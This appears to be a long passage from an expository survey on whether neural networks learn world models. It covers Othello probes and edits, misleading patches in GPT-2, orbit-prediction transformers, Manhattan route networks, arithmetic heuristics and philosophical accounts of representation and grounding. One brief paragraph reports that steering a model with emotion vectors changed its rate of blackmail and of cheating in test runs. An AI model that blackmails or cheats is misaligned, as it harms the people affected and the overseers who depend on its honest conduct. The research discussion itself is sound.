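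Harding illustrates the third criterion, misrepresentation, with an imagined case. The language model BERT wrongly judges the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher attributes the error to BERT treating "waltzes" as a verb. That explanation makes sense only if some state in BERT represents a word's part of speech and can represent it wrongly. Use helps to explain why a system succeeds, and misrepresentation helps to explain why it fails. Harding offers the criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a strict definition.

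The Othello network meets the first criterion because a linear probe can read the board state from its activations, and the second because editing that internal record changes the moves it predicts. It meets the third because a false record explains the particular mistakes the network makes. If an edit records a white disc as black, the network predicts moves that are illegal in the actual game but would be legal if the disc were black.

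A stricter test would examine mistakes the network makes without intervention. The network trained on championship games predicts an illegal move about 5 per cent of the time. When it does, researchers could read the board from its activations and check whether the move would be legal on that board. If so, they could correct the wrong square in the activations and see whether the network switched to a legal move. Harding proposes an intervention like this, called *correct*, for testing the third criterion.

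Not everyone thinks the third criterion is necessary. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) calls it redundant for its own purposes, and Yetman rejects it, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything alone. An Othello network could, for example, record one square wrongly and still find a legal move on the other side of the board. A theory that required only information would also drop the second criterion, use. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that on such a theory there is no special barrier to language models representing the world. The probes alone would then show that the Othello network represents the board. But a probe of the useless first neuron in the three-neuron network would also count as evidence of representation, which is a good reason to require use.

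### Edits that open a new path

Makelov and colleagues built that network to show that an intervention can also mislead. Its activations are 3, 0 and 3 when the input is 3, and 7, 0 and 7 when the input is 7. Suppose a researcher patches from the second case into the first along a direction that mixes the first two neurons equally. The activations become 5, 2 and 3, and the output is 0 × 5 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 7.

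The network behaves exactly as if the input had been 7, although the third neuron, which carries the signal in normal use, still holds 3. The first neuron holds the input but doesn't affect the output, while the second can affect the output but is always 0 in normal use. Patching along a direction that combines them turns the difference in the first into activity in the second, which changes the output through a path the network otherwise never uses. The researcher may mistakenly conclude from this behavior that the network stores its input in the first two neurons.

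The same thing can happen in a real language model. Given a sentence that says Mary and John went shopping and then stops after "John gave a bottle of milk to", GPT-2 Small predicts "Mary". Earlier research had found attention heads that signal which position holds the repeated name, and later heads that use this signal to copy the other name. A layer between them seemed to play almost no part. Makelov and colleagues searched that layer for a direction that would make the model behave as if the two names had swapped places. They also searched the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds its results to and later layers read from.

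The table gives the average fall in the model's preference for the correct name. A fall of 100 per cent means the preference has disappeared, and a larger fall means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| What the researchers patched | Layer with almost no part | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| All activations there | −8% | 123.6% |
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
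| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the first location, one direction appears to have a far larger effect than the whole layer that contains it. Most of this effect vanishes when Makelov and colleagues remove the part of the direction that cannot influence the output, although that part has no effect alone. The direction in the residual stream passes the same test, so they accept it as a real record of the names' positions.

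A defender of the first direction can redescribe the small network by mixing the first two neurons in equal parts, once by adding them and once by subtracting. Both mixtures then carry the input, and their effects on the output are equal and opposite. For an input of 3, the two mixtures and the third neuron contribute 3 − 3 + 3 = 3. The patch changes only the first contribution, from 3 to 7, so the output becomes 7 − 3 + 3 = 7. On this description, the researcher found a real path whose effect another path normally cancels. Makelov and colleagues accept that the choice between the two descriptions is arbitrary for the small network. They think the cancelling description is implausible for GPT-2, because their results suggest that nearly every such layer between two communicating parts would have to contain a perfectly cancelling pair.

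The objection is weaker against the Othello edits. The researchers made those edits in the residual stream and chose them for their effect on a probe's readout of the board, whereas the misleading direction in GPT-2 came from a search for whatever would change the answer. It is also very unlikely that a path the network doesn't normally use would turn edits of individual squares into the right set of legal moves on thousands of different boards.

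### Mappings that do the work

Researchers often want to show that a network carries out a particular algorithm, not just that one variable matters. They map each variable in the algorithm to some of the network's activations, and check that changing the activations has the same effect on the output as changing the variable. Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated, almost any network matches almost any algorithm. They also found mappings that scored perfectly on the task with Mary and John for language models with random weights, even though those models cannot do the task.

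Suppose a network receives two one-digit numbers and must output whether their product is more than 20. It copies the two numbers and looks up the pair in a memorised table of yes and no answers. A researcher proposes that the network multiplies the numbers and compares the product with 20, and tests this using a mapping between the copies and the product. If the copies are 2 and 3, the mapping multiplies them and reports a product of 6. To set the product to 35, the mapping replaces the copies with 5 and 7. The network finds that pair in its table and outputs yes, as the proposed algorithm would. Every such test succeeds, although the mapping does the multiplication and the network only looks up answers.

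The usual reply is to allow only simple mappings. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, three of the Othello researchers, made this a condition in their later definition of a world model. They point out that if the function from activations to the world is very complex, finding one shows mainly that the data contained enough information and that the network did not destroy it. A linear mapping would fail in the multiplication example, since no weighted sum of two numbers always equals their product.

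A rule that admits only linear mappings, as this reply proposes, would miss any variable that a network uses but stores in a complicated form. It would also have rejected the Othello board as long as researchers were looking for black and white discs. So a successful linear edit is strong evidence that a network uses a variable, but a failed one may only mean that the researchers chose the wrong variable to test.

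The later Othello edits pass this test easily. Each edit adds a fixed direction for one square, which contains no information about which lines of discs run through that square. Finding the new legal moves requires comparing the square with its neighbours, and the mapping doesn't do this, so the network must.

### What a convincing intervention needs

An intervention is most convincing when researchers say in advance which outputs should change and which should stay the same. It also helps if they read the variable from the activations with a simple mapping before testing its effect on the output. Two control experiments can catch the errors described above. The same procedure should fail on a network with random weights, and the edit should still work after researchers remove any part of it that cannot affect the output.

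It is important to compare the emotion vectors with an equally strong push in an unrelated direction, because a large enough disturbance might change the rate of blackmail regardless of what it represented. The opposite effects of "desperate" and "calm" are some evidence against this explanation, as is the calm-sounding reasoning in some of the runs with more cheating.

Even a perfect edit shows only that a variable can control the output. To show that a network depends on the variable, researchers also have to remove the information and see whether performance drops. This test can miss a real dependence, because other parts of the network sometimes take over when one part stops working.

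Nanda and colleagues checked at which layer the Othello network first had the whole board right and at which it first had the legal moves right. From about the middle of the game, it sometimes had the moves right before the board, and this became more common towards the end. This also happened when they checked only the squares that made each move legal. Yet editing the network's representation of the board in the second half of the game still worked, with 0.11 errors against 1.99. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has several ways of finding legal moves, some of them simpler than using the full board. Late in the game most squares are full, and an empty square surrounded by discs is quite likely to be a legal move whatever their exact arrangement.

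## Whether networks learn a domain's laws or many local rules

The edits to the Othello network show that it uses a record of where the discs are. They don't show whether it has learned one general rule for turning discs over or hundreds of separate rules, each for a few particular squares. Either would predict moves well on the usual board, but the general rule would work equally well on a larger one.

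Planetary motion is a good domain for studying this difference because astronomers could predict it accurately before anyone knew the law behind it. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses with the Sun at one focus, which was enough to forecast their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force that weakens with the square of the distance, and the same law also applies to cannonballs and tides.

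### Accurate orbits, wrong forces

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that predicts orbits well has also learned Newton's law. They simulated 10 million solar systems with one to ten planets each and recorded the positions at regular intervals. To turn positions into tokens, they divided each of the two coordinates into 7,000 bins. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the resulting 20 billion tokens. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. Its squared error one step ahead was about 1/6,000 that of a forecast that leaves every planet where it is.

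To look for Newton's law of gravitation in the network, they fine-tuned it, which means they continued its training on examples of a new task, in this case predicting the gravitational force on a planet. The law gives this force as F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and star, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. For our solar system, they supplied the true force at 1 per cent of the positions, and the network predicted the rest poorly.

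They next fine-tuned the network on the size of the force in 10,000 other solar systems. They then ran a symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, on its answers. Five random samples of the answers produced five different formulas, all wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and three of the five didn't contain the distance.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. A simpler reading is that it follows no law. All five samples came from the same fine-tuned network, so if its answers had followed any short formula, the five searches should have found roughly the same one.

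The task may seem unfair, because the force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, but its path around a much heavier star hardly does. The simulated planets' masses varied by a factor of up to 10,000, so no one could work out the force from such an orbit alone. The comparison model that did recover the true law received the masses as input.

This explains at most part of the failure. The fine-tuning data included two true forces from each test system, which is enough to determine the effect of the masses. For our solar system, the researchers scaled each planet's forces so that the largest was 1, which makes the masses irrelevant. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion, and its answers again led to a wrong formula.

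### Testing what a network tends to learn

The force is only one quantity, so Vafa and colleagues also devised a general test of a network's inductive bias. If a network has learned a domain's states, it should need only a few examples to learn any new quantity that depends on the state, and should predict that quantity for other inputs based on their states.

Their simplest domain is a row of positions, which MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) compares to lily pads. A frog starts on the first pad and calls out "right", "left" or "stay" with each move, and the network receives only the calls. Consider four inputs:

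1. "Right" leads to pad 2.
2. "Right, stay" leads to pad 2.
3. "Right, right" leads to pad 3.
4. "Right, right, stay" leads to pad 3.

The researchers label each pad 0 or 1 at random, fine-tune a copy of the network on some labelled inputs, and record its predictions for others. They repeat this with new labels and a fresh copy each time.

Suppose four copies predict 0011, 1100, 0000 and 1111 for the four inputs in order. Inputs 1 and 2 always get the same answer, and so do inputs 3 and 4, so the network *respects state*. Inputs 1 and 3 agree in only half the copies, as often as random labels for two pads would, so it also *distinguishes state*. If the copies had predicted only 0000 and 1111, the network would respect state but not distinguish the pads. If they had predicted 0101, 1010, 0000 and 1111, the answers would depend on whether the last call was "stay", and inputs 1 and 2 would agree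 only half the time even though they lead to the same pad.

Vafa and colleagues scale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is what a model without any information would get. The table gives the scores for transformers.

| Training before the test | Five pads: respects state | Five pads: distinguishes state | Othello: respects state | Othello: distinguishes state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
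| Next-token prediction | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |

After ordinary training, the transformer's top prediction was legal 100 per cent of the time on the five pads and 99.9 per cent of the time in Othello. Yet training on Othello games brought no gain on this test. The network's design matters, since an LSTM scored 0.78 and 0.92 on the pads.

The Othello version is hard even for a network that uses the board. Its boards all came from reorderings of the same ten opening moves, so many were nearly identical, and random labels can give opposite answers for two boards that differ by one disc. A network that records the board square by square will tend to give such boards the same answer. It may also keep information about move order, as the Othello network does when it records which discs have just flipped, and this lowers its score for respecting state.

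Earlier training on Othello moves did help with more natural tasks. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned transformers to judge whether black or white had more discs. The one already trained to predict moves was right 95.6 per cent of the time, against 75.4 per cent for one without that training. So the network had learned something about the board that carried over to a new task, even though it did not rely on the board by default for every new task.

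### Boards that allow the same moves

Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks were grouping positions by their legal next moves. In a row of five pads, the frog can make all three calls from pads 2, 3 and 4, so a network can treat these pads alike and still make a legal prediction. In Othello, different boards can allow the same moves. The transformer's score for distinguishing boards was 0.63 when their legal moves differed but only 0.46 when their legal moves were the same. The other four kinds of network showed the same gap in both domains. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to output the whole board, the predicted board often had some discs wrong but allowed exactly the right next moves.

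Treating boards with the same legal next moves as identical hardly affects next-move accuracy. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an imaginary game in which players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program with no information about the board, which treats every column as always open, makes a legal next move in more than 99 per cent of positions. Yet boards with the same legal moves now can have different ones later, so they may have different predictive states.

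### Ellipses or forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the orbit network's failure to three choices in its design.

One was the division into bins. The network starts with a random list of numbers for each of the 7,000 bins, so it has to learn from the data that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501. Liu and colleagues probed these lists in the trained network and recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86. In the network's coordinates, a circular orbit became a few blurred clouds of points. A network cannot calculate distances accurately from such coordinates, let alone a force that depends on the square of the distance. In small experiments with waves, a network with twice as many bins needed about 2.2 times as much data to learn an equally good map.

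Exact coordinates avoid this problem but make forecasts more prone to accumulating errors. A network forecasting many steps ahead builds on its own predictions, so small errors can grow until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. Liu and colleagues reduced these errors by adding random noise to the past positions during training. With suitable noise, exact coordinates gave better forecasts than bins, but the network still did not represent the force precisely.

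The remaining choice was the context, the number of past positions the network receives. Under Newton's law, two are enough to calculate the next position. For the falling stone, the next distance is twice the last one, minus the one before, plus 9.8, which gives 88.2 − 19.6 + 9.8 = 78.4 metres. For a planet, the term that replaces 9.8 depends on where the star is. Suppose the star is at (0, 0), and a planet circling it was at (0.980, −0.199) one step ago and is now at (1, 0). Without gravity, it would continue to (1.020, 0.199). With the time step and star mass that Liu and colleagues used, gravity shifts this by 0.040 towards the star, so the planet moves to (0.980, 0.199).

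If the network has many past positions, it can instead find the ellipse that fits them and continue along it, without calculating a force. The probe results suggest that context length determines which method a network learns. With a context of two positions, the probes recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999 and the ellipse's parameters with an R² of about 0.9. With 100 positions, the R² was about 0.9 for the force and about 0.998 for the ellipse's parameters.

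The network with 100 positions also made better forecasts. Forecasting from two positions magnifies errors. If the current position is wrong by 0.01, the next will be wrong by about 0.02 and the one after by about 0.03. An ellipse fitted to 100 positions averages out such errors. Training for accuracy here favours Kepler's description over Newton's, although Newton's law is more fundamental and applies far more widely. So even near-perfect predictions are weak evidence that a network has found the law behind its data.

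These results also mean that there is no single answer to whether a network represents planetary motion. A network can represent a domain under one description but only roughly, or not at all, under another. A network that lacks the deeper description may still have learned something substantial. Freeborn credits Kepler, who did not have Newton's law, with a greater understanding of the orbits because he could derive the astronomer Tycho Brahe's tables from a compact geometric model.

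Liu and colleagues rely on probes, which do not show that the networks use the force or the ellipse. Part of the force result may follow from arithmetic, because the horizontal and vertical parts of the force are approximately weighted sums of the previous, current and next positions, so a linear probe can find them in any activations that contain all three. The total strength of the force is not such a sum, so recovering it is better evidence. The simulations were also simpler than the original ones, with a star that always had the same mass. Liu and colleagues speculate that only a force-based network could handle situations radically unlike its training data. Testing the networks in such situations would be more informative than probing them.

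### Language models and unfamiliar physics

Because a network trained only on orbits has never processed a physics textbook, Vafa and colleagues also tested three general-purpose models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, they gave each model 450 positions of a planet and the force at 10 of them, labelled only as an "outcome", and asked it to predict the force at the rest.

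Newton's law makes the last outcome in the example prompt easy to predict, because the outcome times the squared distance from the sun should be the same everywhere on the orbit. At position (−26.06, −7.01), the outcome is 2.908 × 10⁻⁵ and the squared distance is 728.3, so the product is 0.02118. At the last position, (−20.28, −15.66), the squared distance is 656.5, so the outcome should be 0.02118/656.5, or about 3.226 × 10⁻⁵.

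Most of the models' answers were poor, and symbolic regression again found wrong formulas, though simpler ones than for the orbit network. This small test does not show that the models lacked Newton's law, which must have appeared many times in their training text. They may have failed to recognise the unlabelled numbers as forces or to carry out hundreds of calculations. Vafa told MIT that the team was asking whether AI has got from predictions to world models yet, not whether it can.

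*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann and Smith, May 2026) gave eleven leading models a better chance to find a law. The test uses 22 simulated worlds with altered physics. In some, gravity follows an unusual power of the distance, and in others, invisible particles pull on the visible ones. A model proposes several rounds of experiments, receives the raw trajectories, and then submits an explanation of the physics and a program that implements it. The best models passed half of the worlds but consistently failed where they had to uncover hidden structure.

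Passing half is hard to explain as recall of textbook physics, since the worlds were designed to depart from it. But the models reach these laws by running experiments and revising written hypotheses, whereas Vafa and colleagues were looking for whether the orbit network had acquired the law just by learning to predict.

### A good map behind bad directions

A network that fails a new task may lack the right representation, or it may have one and fail to use it properly. Research on street maps provides examples of both.

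In a 2024 study, Vafa and colleagues generated routes from a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and trained transformers to predict the next turn. Each route consisted of a start and destination followed by a list of compass directions. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest path for 97 per cent of new trips. But when the researchers replaced 10 per cent of its turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest, only 6 per cent of its routes remained valid. For a network trained on random walks, 51 per cent of routes were valid even when the researchers replaced 75 per cent of the turns.

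The random-walk network still did badly on another test. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, any continuation that is legal after one is legal after the other. The network scored 0.50 out of 1 for treating such routes alike. Vafa and colleagues also tried to reconstruct the city's map from the network's routes, and the result contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. This reconstruction was much further from the real map than one made from correct routes with random errors added at the same rate. They concluded that the network's map was incoherent.

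*World Modeling in Transformers* reports that the random-walk network's activations contain a good map. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, the activations indicated the taxi's position with at least 90 per cent accuracy. The network also uses this information. In one experiment, the researchers changed the position recorded in the activations to a different intersection next to the destination. The network then chose the right turn for the new position in 93 per cent of cases. It never chose that turn without the edit, and did so in 8 per cent of cases when the edit used random intersections.

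The wrong turns have another cause, which is that the signals for thousands of intersections overlap in a small part of the activations. In the test that produced the strange map, the typical destination was 32 moves away, compared with 9 in training. Late in a long ride that is still far from its destination, the signal for the true position can become so weak that another intersection's signal takes over. Strengthening the correct signal raised the share of rides without an illegal turn from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent. It also raised the score for treating equivalent routes alike from 0.52 to 0.69, so a weak signal explains only some of the failures on that test.

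The networks trained on shortest routes did have poor maps. In one of them, only 12.7 per cent of intersections met the same 90 per cent standard, and it failed every ride in the test with overridden turns. Failure on a new task is therefore evidence that a representation is missing, but researchers have to look inside the network to confirm it. A network's design matters as well as its training data. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports substantial gains on the Manhattan task from adding layers, and almost none from making the layers wider.

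The random-walk network's good map also helps to interpret the merging of Othello boards, because it shows that a network can group states by their legal moves and still have a detailed map. Intersections with the same legal turns have similar activations in this network, but it can still distinguish nearly all of them. When it does confuse two intersections, the similarity limits the effect of the error, because a turn that is legal at one is usually legal at the other.

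*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tested chess-trained networks on legal move sequences that an adversary selected to induce illegal moves, and none proved reliable. The networks may lack an accurate representation of the board, or they may have one that becomes inaccurate in unusual games.

### Rules for particular squares and numbers

Evidence for local rules comes from individual neurons as well as from networks' failures. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (jylin04 and three colleagues, 2024) describes several such neurons in the Othello network. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, one neuron shifts the network's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards that player's colour. This rule applies only to those squares, not to similar lines elsewhere on the board. It is sometimes wrong, and later layers then correct the record.

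Other neurons detect arrangements of discs that make a particular move legal. Othello has 1,036 such arrangements, and neurons in just three layers detected about three-quarters of them almost without error. Switching off one of these neurons in the middle layers lowered the probability of the corresponding move by about 1.5 percentage points on average and barely affected other moves. The researchers' best guess is that the network has only a large collection of such rules, though they could not rule out that it also has a compact algorithm.

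One reader of their report argued that such a collection of rules may be close to the best a transformer of this size can do. A person updates the board after every move, but this network cannot feed the board it has worked out back into its early layers for the next move. It has to work out the current board from the list of moves in a fixed number of steps. Even a general rule would need to run separately for every place on the board.

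Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found similar collections of rules in four language models, including two versions of Llama-3. When the smaller Llama-3 model calculates 226 − 68, for example, one neuron responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it makes answers in that range more likely. If other neurons do the same for answers from 130 to 160, and others for answers that end in 8, only 158 fits all three patterns, so no neuron has to calculate the exact answer.

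Nikankin and colleagues found that about 200 neurons per layer, 1.5 per cent of the total, were enough for the model to calculate correctly. They could match 91 per cent of these neurons to recognisable rules. On calculations to which a given kind of rule applied, switching off the neurons for that rule lowered accuracy from 95 per cent by an average of 29 percentage points. They conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or memorised answers, though they caution that models which split numbers into single digits might work differently.

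A general method can also look like a collection of rules when it is examined one neuron at a time. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes work by Feucht and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B, which is closely related to the model that calculated 226 − 68. Llama-3.1-8B uses the same mechanism for ordinary sums and for questions such as which month is six months after August. The mechanism represents numbers on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. A position on one circle matches several numbers, but the positions on all the circles together identify one answer. All numbers that end in 8 share a position on the circle with period 10, so a neuron that responds to that position would look like a separate rule about final digits.

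The bag of heuristics is still real, since the smaller Llama-3 model got some calculations wrong, which a correct algorithm would not. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) notes that rules of thumb and exact calculation may also coexist in the same model.

### When local rules amount to a model

Whether local rules give a network a model of its domain depends on how the rules are connected. The tic-tac-toe table has no representation of the board. In the Othello network, some rules update a shared record of the board and others use it to find legal moves. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes this two-step process and uses decision trees, which are short sequences of yes-or-no questions, to express the rules of individual neurons. The edits to single squares worked because many rules share this record.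 The record is a model of the board even though the rules that maintain it are untidy.

A set of local rules can cover every case. A network with a correct rule for each of Othello's 1,036 arrangements and a correct record of the board would never predict an illegal move, so no test of legal moves on the usual board could distinguish it from a network with one general rule. Nikankin and colleagues accept that heuristics are enough for legal moves in a board game but doubt that any heuristic covers every possible result in arithmetic.

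Some networks also use information about later moves to choose the current one. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the network inside Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program. They found that it represents the best moves for later turns, and that in certain positions its choice of the current move depends heavily on these representations. A network that relied only on simple rules about the current position would not need to represent later moves.

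The Othello network can thus have a model of the board without having learned the game's laws in general form. A person could immediately apply the rule for trapping discs to a ten-by-ten board. But a network whose rules each concern particular squares would have to learn new ones for the added squares, however accurately it had tracked the smaller board.

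## Whether internal structure is about the world or about text

Even when a network has a detailed map, it can be unclear what the map represents. Suppose researchers decode the positions of Europe's cities from a language model's internal states, and editing those states shows that the model uses the positions to answer questions. The positions might represent the cities, or they might represent the statistics of the cities' names, which have much the same structure. Since the states match both, anyone who thinks they represent the cities needs a further reason to think so.

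Whether a model's internal structure is about the world or about text determines what counts as a mistake. If most writers put a town on the wrong coast and the model does too, the model is mistaken if its structure represents where the town is, but not if it represents what people write about the town.

### Any three things match any other three

Matching structure can't supply the reason by itself because it is too easy to find, as the mathematician Newman argued in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928). Newman was responding to the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who held that we can know only the structure of the parts of the world we don't perceive. On Newman's definition, two collections have the same structure if we can pair their members so that one relation holds between members of the first exactly when another relation holds between their partners in the second. For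 example, a diagram of dots, some joined by lines, can have the same structure as a group of people, some of whom know each other.

Oslo is north of Paris, and both are north of Madrid. We can give a cup, a key and a stamp the same structure by pairing them with Oslo, Paris and Madrid, in that order, and defining a relation, "outranks", that holds between the cup and the key, the key and the stamp, the cup and the stamp, and nothing else. If we paired the stamp with Oslo and the cup with Madrid instead, we could define a different relation that also matched. So if we say only that *some* relation makes these objects match the cities, we are saying only that there are three objects. Newman objected to Russell that if we know nothing about the relation involved, we can learn at most how many things the world contains from a claim about its structure.

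Newman anticipated the objection that "outranks" is only a list and that the relation must be a real one. Once the objects have names, real relations are easy to find. The words "cup", "key" and "stamp" are in alphabetical order, so "has a name earlier in the alphabet" holds for exactly the right pairs. That relation is trivial, but Newman saw no way to separate important relations from trivial ones if we know only which things they connect. Votsis (2003), in *Is Structure Not Enough?*, answers on Russell's behalf that the charge of triviality does not show structural claims to be uninformative.

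Probing is less exposed to the objection than Russell was, because researchers fix the relation before they test it. If the relation is order along one particular direction in the activations, three cities will fall in the right north-to-south order by luck one time in six, and ten cities one time in 3,628,800. A probe that works on thousands of new places has not succeeded by luck. But this only rules out coincidence, and the activations also match the statistics of city names more closely than coincidence would explain.

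### Correspondences that a system exploits

In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) argues that a correspondence can count as representation only if the system uses it. Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. Eagles are usually higher off the ground than leopards, and leopards higher than snakes, so some relation among the three calls corresponds to height. But a monkey that hears the eagle call doesn't compare it with the other two, so this correspondence plays no part in its escape, and the calls do not represent height.

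Rats, by contrast, have place cells in their brains, each of which fires when the rat is in a particular place, and cells for neighbouring places tend to activate one another. When the rat rests, the cells fire in sequences that correspond to routes. Shea supposes, in line with current evidence, that the rat compares sequences leading to food and follows the shortest. If so, the rat finds a short route because activation between cells matches closeness between places.

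Shea's account requires three things of a correspondence before it gives internal states their content:

1. Later processing responds systematically to the relation among the internal states.
2. The things and relations at the other end matter to the system, given its functions.
3. The match helps to explain how the system performs those functions, and does so without mediation.

The last phrase excludes a correspondence with one thing that helps only because that thing matches another. Suppose someone built a rat's maze to the plan of the gardens at Versailles. The rat's mental map of the maze would also match the gardens, but the rat would find its food because the map matches the maze.

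A system has the function of producing an outcome if it produces that outcome reliably in varied conditions, and if natural selection, the organism's survival or learning from feedback has reinforced its tendency to do so. Deliberate design also gives a system functions, but Shea sets these aside because they depend on what the designer had in mind. Learning alone can give a behaviour a function. If a child learns to clap because it makes a parent smile, the clapping has the function of producing the smile, regardless of how humans evolved. A network can therefore have functions without having evolved, and those functions depend on its training.

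### What next-token training rewards

In next-token training, the feedback is the loss, which depends only on the text. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) concludes that a model's task under this training is to produce probable continuations. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but most people haven't heard and still write "Warsaw". A model with only this training succeeds when it writes "Warsaw", because that is still the likely word.

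Companies usually train chatbots further by having people compare pairs of answers. A second network learns to predict their preferences, and its scores serve as feedback for the language model. Williams argues that if the reviewers look for honest and helpful answers, truth is part of what causes the model to answer as it does. Such a model's task is to answer correctly, and it fails when it says "Warsaw" after the move. Harding's criteria for representation let the researcher stipulate the task, whereas Williams thinks the model's history should determine it.

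A task that is only about text can still require states that are about the world. Someone guessing what tomorrow's newspapers will say about the weather might find a barometer useful. Similarly, Williams imagines a model that has to continue a text by a writer who is bad at geography. The model might start from the true capitals and then adjust its answer to fit the writer. But another model might go straight from "Poland" to "Warsaw" because the words occur together, and the task alone does not determine which method a model uses.

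Williams therefore divides the question in two. The first part, *causal sensitivity*, is whether the relation among internal states affects the output. There is some evidence that it does. Merullo and colleagues found that language models answer questions about capitals partly by adding a particular vector to their activations. When the researchers added the vector from the Polish case while the model was processing "China", the model moved towards "Beijing". The edit had no effect in 37 per cent of cases.

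*Success relevance* is the condition that the model does better because its states match one structure rather than another. Testing for it requires cases in which the structures differ. For example, "Australia" may well occur more often with "Sydney" than with the capital, "Canberra", and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with "Abuja". Williams proposes adjusting the model's activations to match either the true capitals or the common word pairs more closely, and checking which change helps more. A change helps a model trained only on next-token prediction if it makes the actual text more probable across many contexts, and it helps a model trained to be truthful if the model then produces more true answers.

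Nobody in Williams's survey had run the full test. Chen and colleagues came closest in 2023, when they used a probe for latitude and longitude to push two models' activations towards or away from a city's true position. The models became much worse at naming the city's country when their activations were pushed away, and slightly better when they were pushed towards it. This is good evidence that the models use the information. However, Chen and colleagues scored the answers for truth, although the models had learned only to predict text, and they did not try adjusting the activations towards word statistics instead. The result is what one would expect whether the map is about cities or about names.

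### The vector grounding problem

A dictionary defines words by other words, so a reader who knows none of them can look words up forever without learning what any of them refers to. Philosophers call this the symbol grounding problem. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) raises it for neural networks, which compute with vectors rather than words. It asks how a list of numbers that a network learned from text could be about something in the world, such as lemons.

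In "The Vector Grounding Problem", Mollo and Millière distinguish five kinds of grounding. A state for "lemon" might be linked to representations of a sour taste (sensorimotor grounding), to words such as "citrus" (relational), to an encyclopedia's entry on lemons (epistemic), or to an understanding between two speakers about which fruit they mean (communicative). Only referential grounding connects the state to lemons themselves, and they argue that only this kind is essential. In their view, a state is grounded in this way if it carries information about the thing through a suitable causal connection and a history of selection has given it the function of carrying that information. They think language models can meet both conditions without cameras or bodies.

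The causal connection from lemons to text is indirect because it runs through people. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) describes a similar route, in which people's habits of referring to things leave patterns in language and training turns those patterns into stable numerical relations. Williams points out that people often write about things that are absent, past or imaginary, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that a coconut is nearby. But this matters less for facts that stay the same. A state can carry information about where Tokyo is even if nobody who wrote about Tokyo was there at the time.

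The condition about function is harder to meet. Coelho Mollo and Millière, like Williams, appeal to training on people's judgements, but Shea's example of a clapping child raises a problem for this appeal. The child's clapping has the function of making the parent smile, and by the same reasoning a chatbot's answers have the function of pleasing the reviewers. Pleasing the reviewers and telling the truth coincide as long as the reviewers know the facts, but reviewers share many of the mistakes found in text.

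This objection can be answered without assuming that the reviewers are right. Suppose the parent smiles only when the child claps in time with the music. To win smiles reliably, the child has to follow the beat, and a brain state that tracks the beat helps because it matches the music. The function is still to produce a smile, but the state is about the beat. In the same way, a model whose function is to win approval could have states about Poland, if tracking Poland is how it wins approval. This defence also makes human feedback less special, because it works equally well for a model whose function is to predict text. In both cases, what a state is about depends on why it helps, and a general description of the training does not settle that.

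Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but holds that the problem remains unsolved.

### Models of text and models of language

Ruyant's *What do Large Language Models Represent?* draws on scientific models and maps to argue that what a model represents depends on norms of proper use, which come from its makers, from institutions or from established practice. For example, a person who navigates Brussels with a map of Lisbon is misusing the map, and their intention does not make it a map of Brussels. By this standard, a language model represents a class of appropriate texts. The class is artificial because the makers shape it when they filter the training data and reward some answers over others.

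Ruyant gives three reasons for thinking that language models do not represent the world directly:

1. Many tokens are fragments. Some models split "undesired" into "und", "es" and "ired", and fragments of words do not stand for anything in the world.
2. The models learn from texts, whereas a model of molecules learns from data about molecules.
3. Their makers call them models of language.

A chatbot that invents a fact is therefore not failing at its job, because nobody designed it to be accurate about the world. Ruyant compares talking to a chatbot to taking part in a fiction. The user imagines a conversation, and the model helps to work out how it would go. The text can still become real when somebody adopts it, just as a bridge that engineers imagined with the help of a model becomes real when they build it.

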